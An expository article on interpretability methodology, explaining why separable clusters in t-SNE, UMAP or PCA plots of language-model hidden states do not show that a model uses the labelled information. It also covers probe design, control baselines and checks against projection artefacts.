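# Separable clusters in plots of hidden states versus information the model uses

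## What a cluster plot of hidden states shows and what is claimed from it

A cluster plot of hidden states is a scatter plot of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Each point represents one text, and its colour shows a label that a researcher gave the text, such as the task it sets, the language it is in, or whether the statement in it is true. In many published plots, the colours form separate clusters. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, often take these clusters as evidence about what the model has understood or how it reasons. That conclusion depends on several facts, and the plot provides evidence about only some of them.

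### How researchers make the plot

A language model such as GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In the small version of GPT-2, each hidden state has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

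Layers add to the hidden state; they do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a formula for this, which for a model's first two layers comes to

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the token's starting list and each a and m is the contribution of one layer's attention and MLP. Deeper states have more terms. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

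To make the plot, a researcher labels a set of texts, runs them through the model, and saves each text's hidden state at one chosen layer and token position. A projection then maps each of these vectors to a point in two dimensions. The common projections are PCA, which keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The researcher usually uses the labels only to colour the points, not to compute the projection.

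Studies vary a good deal in which layer and token they plot. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) plotted hidden states from layer 28 of Qwen 2.5 7B at the stop token, which marks the end of the model's output. Other researchers use the last token of the prompt or average over all of its tokens. Plots of the same model on the same texts can therefore show different vectors.

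Researchers often discuss these plots alongside probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the label from hidden states while the model stays fixed. Like a plot, it only shows what information the hidden states contain. In an intervention, the researcher edits the model's internal state during a run and checks whether the output changes.

### The GPT-2 task clusters

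*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025), a workshop paper mostly about prompting and fine-tuning, gives an easy-to-follow example of drawing a conclusion from a plot of hidden states. Raja and Vats used three models, distilgpt2 (a compressed GPT-2), gpt2 and the larger gpt2-medium. The inputs were synthetic prompts for sentiment classification, addition and question answering. For each prompt, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over all the tokens, then projected the averages with t-SNE at perplexity 3. Perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE tries to keep close to each point. They do not state how many prompts they used.

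In the resulting plots, Raja and Vats saw partial overlap between the tasks for distilgpt2, groups that begin to separate for gpt2, and well-separated groups for gpt2-medium. They also trained a logistic regression probe to predict the task from the same kind of averaged vector. Over ten random splits into training and test prompts, its mean accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. Guessing would give 33% if the three task types were equally common. Raja and Vats call this a consistent improvement with model size, although gpt2, the mid-sized model, has the lowest score. Without the number of prompts, a reader cannot tell whether the seven-point gap between distilgpt2 and gpt2 is due to chance.

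The clusters are least distinct in distilgpt2 but still partly separable. Without running an intervention, they conclude that this supports the hypothesis that "transformer models begin to form task-aware abstractions early in scale", and that these abstractions become easier to decode as models grow.

A second set of plots in the same paper covers four tasks (sentiment, addition, grammar correction and plurals) at perplexity 5, again with averaged final-layer states. This time distilgpt2 has the compact, well-separated groups, and gpt2-medium has smooth transitions between tasks. Raja and Vats read the compact groups as a sign of "hard-coded task awareness" and the smooth transitions as a sign of more abstract encoding. If compact groups and smooth transitions can both count as evidence of abstraction, the plots are not a test of it.

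Papers often draw conclusions about a model from cluster plots, and not only for small models. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) drew t-SNE plots of last-token states from five of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The task clusters were sharper after instruction tuning, which they took as "further evidence" that tuning makes the middle layers task-specific, though they also had a separate measure of similarity between models. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses clusters of sentence types to draw conclusions about the kind of category structure that BERT, an older text-encoding model, has learned. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports that points for different languages mix in the middle layers of Qwen2-7B, and takes this lack of clusters to suggest that those layers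 encode "more universal semantic representations".

### Five claims inside one conclusion

A sentence like the one about task-aware abstractions packs several claims together. Laid out from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The plot has groups that match the labels.
2. The hidden states have those groups too, in the full space.
3. The groups differ in the property that the labels name.
4. Later steps in the model's computation use that difference.
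5. This use is part of the reasoning behind the answer.

Each claim can be false even when the one above it is true. The lower claims also don't imply all of the higher ones, since a model can use a property that no plot separates. A plot without clear clusters is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the property.

Colouring points by label can make a plot seem to have clusters when it has none. A cluster is a group of points closer to each other than to other points. Labelled hidden states are separable if a boundary divides them by label, and linearly separable if that boundary is flat. An even cloud of points, blue on the left and orange on the right, is perfectly separable but contains no clusters, and in grey it would look like one blob. The partial overlap in the distilgpt2 plot may be a case of this kind, which a reader could check by removing the colours.

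Even if the plotted points form distinct groups, the projection may have produced them, since no map from 768 dimensions to two can keep all the distances, and t-SNE in particular can open gaps that the full space does not have. The probe results are the only evidence in the GPT-2 study that comes from the full vectors, and they fit the plots badly. If the three groups for gpt2-medium were as compact and distinct in the full space as in the plot, a linear probe should classify nearly every test prompt correctly, but it got only 73% right. Elsewhere in the paper, probe accuracy for gpt2-medium is near 90% in the final layers in a layer-by-layer version of the same test, and Raja and Vats do not explain the difference. A probe measures decodability, which is how well it predicts a label on examples outside its training set. Decodability here is above chance, which is a weaker finding than cleanly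 separated groups.

Even groups that exist in the full space can reflect a property other than the one named in the caption. Addition prompts contain digits and plus signs, while questions tend to open with words such as "who" or "what". An average over all tokens picks up these surface differences directly, so a model that only registered which characters it had received could produce the same three groups. In that case, "task-aware" would be too strong a description. Azizian and colleagues showed how properties can be confused in this way by colouring a plot both by dataset and by correctness. They collected answers to questions from seven datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. The points grouped mainly by dataset, with biology and mathematics clearly apart, and only secondarily by correctness. If the right answers had come mostly from mathematics and the wrong ones mostly from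 biology, a plot coloured only by correctness would have shown two clear groups, which readers could have mistaken for evidence that the model represents truth.

### A model that stores the topic and never reads it

The largest gap is between the third claim and the fourth. A model uses information in a hidden state if changing that information, and little else, changes the model's output in the way we would expect from the information. An invented example shows how the first three claims can all be true of a model that doesn't use the information.

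Give the model 768 numbers per hidden state and set three of them aside. The first layer recognises the topic of the prompt and writes the number 20 into one of the three reserved places: the first for sentiment, the second for arithmetic, the third for factual questions. The other two hold 0. Every later layer has a weight of zero on the reserved places, and so does the final step, which turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next token. No later layer writes to those places either, so the marker survives in the sum to the end. (The example leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues also omit from their formula.)

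Suppose that the remaining 765 numbers put any two prompts about 10 units apart, whatever their topics. Two arithmetic prompts are then about 10 apart in the full space. An arithmetic prompt and a sentiment prompt also differ by 20 in two of the reserved places, so they are about √(10² + 20² + 20²) = 30 apart. With a reasonable number of prompts, a t-SNE plot would show three clearly separate clusters, and a probe would score close to 100%. The groups exist in the activations, and they differ in topic because the topic marker separates them.

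Erasing the marker, or swapping the arithmetic marker for the sentiment one, changes neither the next-token scores nor the answer. Each score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, and the weight on the marker is zero, so the marker contributes 0 × 20 before it is erased and 0 × 0 afterwards.

The invented model can still be good at its tasks. It may answer addition prompts with numbers and film reviews with "positive" or "negative", using the other 765 places to produce these answers. The clusters would then match its behaviour prompt by prompt without helping to produce it.

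Training is unlikely to produce weights of exactly zero, but it can leave unused information in a model, because it adjusts weights to reduce prediction error and harmless unused information causes no error. A mathematical result also gives reason to expect plenty of unused information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a model of the GPT type almost surely gives any two different prompts different last-token states. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two states that matched. They also rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof.

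The last-token state therefore determines every property of the prompt, including useless ones such as whether its number of letters is even, so the presence of a property in the state is not evidence that the model uses it. Clean clusters show more than presence, because they mean that a simple classifier can recover the property, but the invented model has clean clusters too.

Some trained models come close to carrying information they don't use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to close each bracket with the matching type. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the directions that carried depth did not lower the models' accuracy. Blocking attention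 from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. Further tests suggested that the attention mechanism does use the depth and distance directions when it computes where to attend, so it is safer to conclude that the models did not need the depth information than that they did not use it.

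A model can also fail to use information that would have helped it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on final-layer states identified the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

Models can use information that is decodable from their hidden states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested language models on sequences of symbols that depend on an unseen, changing condition. The best available estimate of that condition was decodable from the models' states, and editing the part of the state that carried it steered the output. Simple counts of which symbol follows which were also highly decodable, but the models seemed to bypass them when the task required tracking the unseen condition, a difference that a probe alone would not have revealed.

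The vectors in the GPT-2 plots raise a further problem for the claim that the model uses the information. Raja and Vats took states from the final layer and averaged them over all tokens, but the model does not compute this average. No layer follows the final one, and the scores for the first token of an answer are computed from only the final-layer state of the prompt's last token. Clusters among the averages could be a trace of task information that the model used in earlier layers, but showing this would require editing the states at an earlier layer.

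Even a successful edit would not settle the claim about reasoning. Suppose a researcher swaps the task marker in a real model while it processes "17 + 25 =", and the model answers "positive" instead of "42". By the definition above, the model uses task information. But the marker may only select the type of answer, a number or a sentiment word, while the sum itself comes from somewhere else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for refusals of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If an edit at that layer causes refusals, then editing there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of attack.

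## Checking that the plot reflects groups in the activations

How accurately a plot shows groups in the full space depends on the projection. t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve which points are near neighbours and lose most information about how far apart points are. Their plots are therefore fairly good evidence that texts with the same label have neighbouring hidden states, but poor evidence that wide gaps separate the hidden states of different labels.

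### How t-SNE, UMAP and PCA place the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It uses five steps to give each of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ a position yᵢ in the plane.

1. For each point i, t-SNE computes an affinity to every other point j. The affinity is highest for the nearest points and falls off along a bell curve:

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

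   The sum runs over all points except i, so the affinities of point i add up to 1.

2. It chooses the width σᵢ of each point's bell curve to match the perplexity, a number that the researcher sets. If a point spreads its affinity evenly over 30 others, its perplexity is 30. In general, t-SNE picks the σᵢ at which the entropy of the affinities equals log₂ of the chosen perplexity.

3. It combines the two directions into one number per pair, Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

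4. It gives the points starting positions in the plane, usually random ones, and computes affinities there with a different curve, where the sum runs over all pairs:

   Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

5. It moves the points in small steps that bring Q closer to P, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

   KL = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

The KL divergence rises sharply when two points with a large P end up far apart, so t-SNE keeps near neighbours together. The divergence is much less sensitive to the distances between points that were never neighbours. The curve that step 4 uses in the plane has a heavier tail than a bell curve, so t-SNE stretches moderate distances in the plot. A bell curve with σ = 1 falls to 1% of its peak at a distance of about 3, while the step 4 curve falls to 1% at about 10.

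Most t-SNE implementations use early exaggeration, which multiplies every Pᵢⱼ by a constant during the first iterations to pull neighbours into tight clumps. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) reports that van der Maaten and Hinton used a constant of 4 and that van der Maaten's later implementation uses 12.

UMAP (2018) first builds a graph linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. A link from point i has weight exp(−(d − d₁)/σᵢ), where d is the link's length, d₁ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale set for each point. Pairs without a link have weight zero. UMAP then picks links at random, in proportion to their weights. For each link, it moves the two linked points closer together in the plot and moves one of them away from a few randomly chosen points.

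Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this procedure minimises on average. They found that the push is far weaker than UMAP's published formula implies, and that the layout depends mostly on which points have links and hardly at all on the weights. In one test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat, two-dimensional ring and started it from the correct layout. UMAP shrank the width of the ring almost to a line. Groups in a UMAP plot can therefore look tighter than they are, even when the data are already two-dimensional.

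PCA plots each vector's coordinates along the two perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Two points can't be farther apart in this plot than in the full space, so any gap in the plot also exists in the data. The gap may still be small compared with the distances in the remaining dimensions, and PCA hides groups that differ only in directions with little variance. PCA can also mislead when the data have no structure. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) notes that PCA on equidistant points amounts to a random projection, which can show apparent structure and outliers.

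### Clumps in random data

t-SNE can show groups in data that have none. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points at random from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions and plotted them at several perplexities. Nearly all pairs of such points are about 14 units apart, give or take 1, so the data contain no groups. At perplexity 2, the plot nevertheless seemed to show dramatic clusters. At perplexity 30, it showed a fairly even cloud.

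The algorithm creates the clumps. At perplexity 2, each point has a strong affinity to only about two others, which happen to be slightly closer than the rest. t-SNE pulls these neighbours together and spreads everything else out, which breaks the cloud into small pieces.

Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity, and the first set of GPT-2 task plots used a perplexity of 3, which is below that range. A perplexity that low could have split a continuous cloud, with sentiment prompts at one end and addition prompts at the other, into islands of one colour each. Random clumping can't explain why the groups matched the tasks, because points grouped by chance would have had mixed colours.

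Wattenberg and colleagues also showed that the sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot carry no information. They plotted two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two looked about the same size. This happens because t-SNE gives points in sparse regions a wider bell curve, which evens out differences in density.

Distances between clusters are unreliable too. In another test, one pair of groups was five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points per group, the plot showed this at perplexity 50, but at lower perplexities the groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. Researchers often interpret these features anyway. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business.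 In 65% of them, the researchers interpreted several clusters in a projection, for example by comparing them, and misreadings were common.

### Why the plot cannot show how distinct the groups are

A sensible perplexity prevents most random clumps, but it doesn't make the white space between clusters meaningful. To see why, we need a measure of how distinct groups are in the full space. A common one is the silhouette score. For a given point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is

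s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the whole dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight groups that are far apart and close to 0 for groups that are barely distinct. It is negative if points are closer to another group than to their own. The invented model with a topic marker, whose states were 10 apart within a topic and 30 apart between topics, would score (30 − 10)/30 = 0.67.

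Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a reader cannot infer this score from a t-SNE plot. Take any labelled dataset with a positive score and any fraction, such as one hundredth. Then there is a second dataset of the same size with one hundredth of the score, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both, at every perplexity. (Formally, the two datasets have the same stationary points, which are the layouts at which t-SNE has no reason to move any point further.)

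The proof uses the formula in step 1. Suppose we add a constant C to every squared distance d². Each exponential then becomes

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−d²/2σ²) × exp(−C/2σ²)

The extra factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. None of the affinities change, and the same σ still gives the right perplexity. No later step uses the original vectors, so the plot doesn't change either.

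t-SNE can draw the same plot for two datasets with very different silhouette scores. Suppose that in the first dataset, any two points in the same group are 1 apart and any two points in different groups are 2 apart. The silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives a second dataset, with squared distances of 101 and 104 instead of 1 and 4. The distances are now √101 ≈ 10.05 within groups and √104 ≈ 10.20 between groups, so the score falls to 0.15/10.20, or about 0.015.

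Giving each point a new dimension of its own and moving it √50 along that dimension produces points with these larger distances. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Hidden states could come close to this construction. If each text contributes details that few other texts share, those details add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so they have little effect on the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this can help t-SNE find faint groups beneath a lot of unrelated variation. They plotted samples from two Gaussian groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became more equal, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. Such a plot can help a researcher find out whether any groups exist, but it doesn't show how distinct they are.

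Bergam and colleagues applied the same construction to measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The resulting "impostor" dataset had much weaker groups, but its t-SNE plot was hard to tell apart from the original's. The two datasets' UMAP plots also looked much alike, although the clusters changed position. Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which makes the cancellation inexact. In simulations with this extra step, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

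The impostor keeps the order of the distances, however, so in the example above each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own group both before and after the shift. The plot correctly shows that such neighbours exist, but it makes a 1.5% difference in distance look the same as a 100% difference.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that almost identical data can give completely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances between points differ by as small a percentage as we like. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all equally far apart, they found that changing the squared distances by at most 1% led to strikingly different plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data. Many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances between points. If a set of hidden states does too, small differences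 in those distances could determine what its plot looks like.

### Real groups that the plot hides

A plot can also fail to show groups that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE plot showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared from the plot.

A single point can do this because of how distances work in many dimensions. If each of 2,000 coordinates has a spread of 1, a point is about √2000 ≈ 45 away from its group's centre but about √4000 ≈ 63 away from other members of the group. If the groups are not too far apart, a point placed at the overall mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes up a large share of their affinity. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. Adding the extra point to the original 400 changed a PCA plot little,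 and UMAP was less sensitive to a single point than t-SNE.

Bergam and colleagues ran a test closer to plots of hidden states, using vectors that the language model RoBERTa had computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points near the averages of large groups of articles could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not have this effect, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters. The researchers chose the harmful points deliberately, so the test does not measure how often ordinary texts would lower the score this much.

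t-SNE's handling of the far-away points is a failure of its own. Bergam and colleagues proved that no t-SNE plot of a large dataset can show a single point separated from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. Someone looking for a few unusual hidden states should not rely on t-SNE to reveal them.

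A better algorithm would not solve all of these problems. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for most possible patterns of which points are neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. This typically holds even when the data have clear groups. They cite an older theorem that, for nearly all patterns on 300 points, an exact layout needs at least 20 dimensions. Neighbours in real data may follow a simpler pattern than a typical random one, so these results don't predict how many errors a particular plot contains.

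### What the plots get right

t-SNE also comes with a guarantee. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that it recovers groups that are distinct enough. They assume that points in the same group have affinities above a certain minimum, that the starting positions are close together, and that the exaggeration constant and the step size are in a suitable range. Under these conditions, each group contracts exponentially fast into a small ball during the early exaggeration phase. The less affinity its points have to points in other groups, the smaller the ball. With random starting positions, two groups are very unlikely to end up in the same place.

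This is compatible with the exaggeration theorem because Linderman and Steinerberger state their assumptions in terms of affinities, not distances. In the example with distances of 1 and 2, the original and the shifted dataset have identical affinities, so if one meets the conditions, the other does too, and t-SNE recovers the groups in both. Their guarantee also assumes that the data have groups. It doesn't imply that every plot with clusters comes from such data, and the 500 random points at perplexity 2 are a counterexample.

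Researchers in single-cell genomics disagree about whether these guarantees are enough in practice. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, project the cells with t-SNE or UMAP, and colour them by cell type. Plots of hidden states are made in much the same way, so the arguments apply to them fairly well too.

Chari and Pachter argue that the plots do more harm than good. For each cell, they compared the 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with the 30 nearest in the full space. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was above 0.7 across datasets, where 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they share no members. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. Chari and Pachter also ranked the cell types by how close they are to each other, and found correlations of at most 0.4 between the rankings in the plot and in the full space.

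For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while roughly preserving distances. They then measured how well the plot's distances between cell types and spread within each type correlated with those in the full space. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary too.

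Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures are about distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They therefore scored the same layouts on four other measures:

| Measure | What it captures | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy | How often a cell's 10 nearest neighbours in the plot are of the same type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
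| Neighbour recall | How many of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours in the plot are also among its 10 nearest in the full space | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score in the plot | How compact and separate the types are in the plot | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well a clustering of the plotted points matches the types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

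Both sides' numbers can be correct. Recall was below 40% for every method, so even the better plots replace most of a cell's exact neighbours, but usually with cells of the same type. For a claim about labelled groups, preserving the neighbours' type matters more than preserving the exact neighbours, and on this point Lause and colleagues have the stronger case. Plots that score above 90% are not arbitrary, given that the elephant stays below 62%.

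Lause and colleagues also found that silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than for the same cells in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in high-dimensional data are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. Given the exaggeration theorem, the plots may instead be adding separation that the data do not have. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but in either case the white space in the plot overstates the distances in the data.

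The two groups also disagree about how well neighbours predict a cell's type. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from the 50 nearest neighbours were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues, using 10 neighbours and partly different datasets, found that accuracy in the plots was similar to or higher than in the full space. Both groups agree that the plots distort distances and that researchers should not use them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues, who defend the plots, still recommend checking any insight in the full space by other means.

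### Colours from a clustering algorithm

In all of these tests, the colours should come from a source other than the plotted vectors. If an algorithm assigns the colours by grouping those same vectors, the colours are almost guaranteed to match the positions. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used such colours in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a study of the reasoning steps that language models write out before they answer a question. They turned each step into a vector and sorted the vectors into five groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they then plotted the vectors with t-SNE and coloured each point by its k-means group. They describe "clear separation with minimal overlap" and conclude that reasoning steps "naturally fall into functionally distinct groups".

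The colours would have separated even if the steps had no natural groups. When k-means is set to find five groups, it returns five, even if the points fill a square evenly. Nearby points mostly get the same colour because they usually share a nearest centre, and t-SNE keeps nearby points together, so the plot shows five patches of colour with little overlap. Only gaps that remain visible without the colours would count as evidence of groups, subject to the problems described above.

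To make this plot, Yu and colleagues took the final-layer hidden states of each step's tokens, reduced them to 128 dimensions, and stacked them into a matrix X. They computed XᵀX, a table of how the dimensions vary together, and added it to the tables of all earlier steps in the same answer. Each point consists of the 64 largest eigenvalues of this running total, so the points in this plot aren't hidden states either. These eigenvalues can only grow or stay the same as steps are added. Points can therefore separate by how much text came before them, whatever the steps are about.

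The reported positions of the groups fit this explanation. In the Llama model's answers to questions about social situations, the earliest group has an average position of 1.16, so it must consist mostly of first steps. Yu and colleagues read the texts in each group, gave the groups names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis", and took their regular order within answers as support for these names. But a running total would put the groups in order even if the names were wrong. The names may still be correct, since first steps probably tend to frame the problem.

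Circularity can also be harder to spot. Chari and Pachter note that common software packages for single-cell data pass the same graph of nearest neighbours to the clustering algorithm and the projection, so the two may agree only because they started from the same graph. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that, with suitable settings, the early exaggeration phase of t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering, a common clustering algorithm, and they warn against using the two to verify each other. The problem also affected the single-cell dispute, since the cell types in those datasets came from clustering. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types and reached the same conclusions.

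Labels such as the task of a prompt or the truth of a statement don't have this problem, as long as the researcher assigned them without looking at the hidden states.

### How to check a plot

Someone with access to the hidden states can test a plot in an afternoon, in three steps.

The first check is to vary the perplexity and the random seed. Reasonable perplexities for a few hundred points are 5, 15, 30 and 50, with about five seeds for each. The perplexity has to stay below the number of points. Each run should continue until the layout stops changing, because Wattenberg and colleagues found that runs stopped too early produce strange, pinched shapes. They also found that the layout can depend on the seed. Five runs on a knotted loop at perplexity 2 produced two unbroken circles and three different broken shapes, while five runs at perplexity 50 produced practically the same picture each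 time. Groups that appear at only one perplexity, or with only some seeds, are probably artefacts. Groups that always appear may still be exaggerated, because the exaggeration theorem holds at every perplexity.

The second step is to plot random data that resemble the hidden states but have no groups. The simplest way is to draw the same number of points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, then apply the same preprocessing and settings. Both plots should be in grey. The random data share the overall shape of the real data, including any direction in which the labels differ, but they form one continuous cloud. If the random plot shows clusters as well separated as those in the real plot, the clusters in the real plot are not evidence of groups.

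The third step compares the plot with the full space directly, and it is the most informative. Three numbers are enough:

- Neighbour recall is the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours in the plot that are also among its 10 nearest in the full space. For 300 prompts, a random layout would score about 10/299, or 3%. The t-SNE and UMAP plots that Lause and colleagues defend scored between 15% and 40%.
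- Label agreement is the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours in the full space that have the same label. With three equally common tasks, the chance level is about 33%. Recomputing the number many times with shuffled labels shows how far it varies by luck.
- The silhouette score of the labels should be computed twice, once in the plot and once in the full space, with shuffled labels as a baseline for both.

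Suppose that these checks give a label agreement of 95% and a silhouette score of 0.7 in the plot but 0.02 in the full space, where shuffled labels score about 0. A paper can then report that hidden states for the same task are usually neighbours, but not that the model keeps the tasks in widely separated clusters, because most of that separation comes from t-SNE. The difference between tasks may still be important to the model despite the low score, since it may lie along a few of the 768 dimensions and so have little effect on a score computed from all of them.

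## Measuring separation with probes and control tasks

A linear probe can find a difference between groups that barely affects the silhouette score, because it learns a separate weight for each dimension. But with enough dimensions, it can also separate hidden states by any labels, even random ones.

### Why separability is cheap in many dimensions

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts the labellings a flat boundary can separate. Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which is possible in 2ᴺ ways. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

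C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

Points are in general position when no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. Hidden states of different texts rarely align in any of these ways.

For three points on a sheet of paper, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all 2³ labellings. For four points it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which adjacent corners always have different labels. In general, a flat boundary can separate every labelling as long as N is at most d + 1.

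Suppose a researcher collects 750 hidden states from Mistral Small 3, which has 5,120 numbers per hidden state. For every one of the 2⁷⁵⁰ possible labellings, a flat boundary exists that separates the two labels. A boundary has 5,120 weights w and an offset b, and it separates the labels if w·xᵢ + b equals +1 for every state with one label and −1 for every state with the other. This gives 750 equations with 5,121 unknowns, and general position ensures that the equations don't contradict each other.

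A probe can therefore score 100% on these 750 states whatever the labels mean. If the labels came from coin tosses, the same probe would get about 50% of new states right. Only accuracy on examples held out of training is evidence about the label. Raja and Vats's GPT-2 task probes do not have this problem, because their scores of 60% to 73% come from test prompts.

As the number of states grows, labels are less likely to be separable by chance. The share of separable labellings falls to one half at N = 2(d + 1), which is 10,242 states for Mistral Small 3, and is practically zero at 12,000. Perfect separation of a much larger set is therefore evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states, but it doesn't show how well the boundary would work on new texts.

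### How to train and test a linear probe

For two labels, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. With more than two labels, the probe computes one weighted sum per label. Suppose the 750 states come from 150 questions, each worded in five ways.

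The researcher should split the data by question, for example into 90 questions for training, 30 for validation and 30 for the final test. If she split the 750 states at random in the same proportions, about 97% of the test states would have another wording of the same question in the training set, so the probe could do well by recognising questions.

The training set now has 450 states in 5,120 dimensions, so many different sets of weights fit it perfectly. Regularisation favours small weights by adding a penalty to the training error, usually λ‖w‖², where λ is a constant. With small weights, the probe has to rely on large differences between states instead of tiny ones that happen to match the training labels. The researcher picks the λ that works best on the validation questions.

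She should also use the validation questions to choose the layer. Mistral Small 3 has 40 layers. If the labels were coin tosses and she had 150 independent test states, accuracy at each layer would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of 40 independent results would average about 59%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states, and testing only the layer chosen on the validation questions removes it. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and splits.

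The test accuracy needs a margin of error that accounts for similar results across wordings of the same question. An accuracy of 90% on 150 independent states has a 95% margin of about 5 points. If the probe gets all five wordings of a question either right or wrong, the test has only 30 independent results, and the margin is about 11 points. Resampling whole questions many times and recomputing the accuracy each time gives a margin that fits either case.

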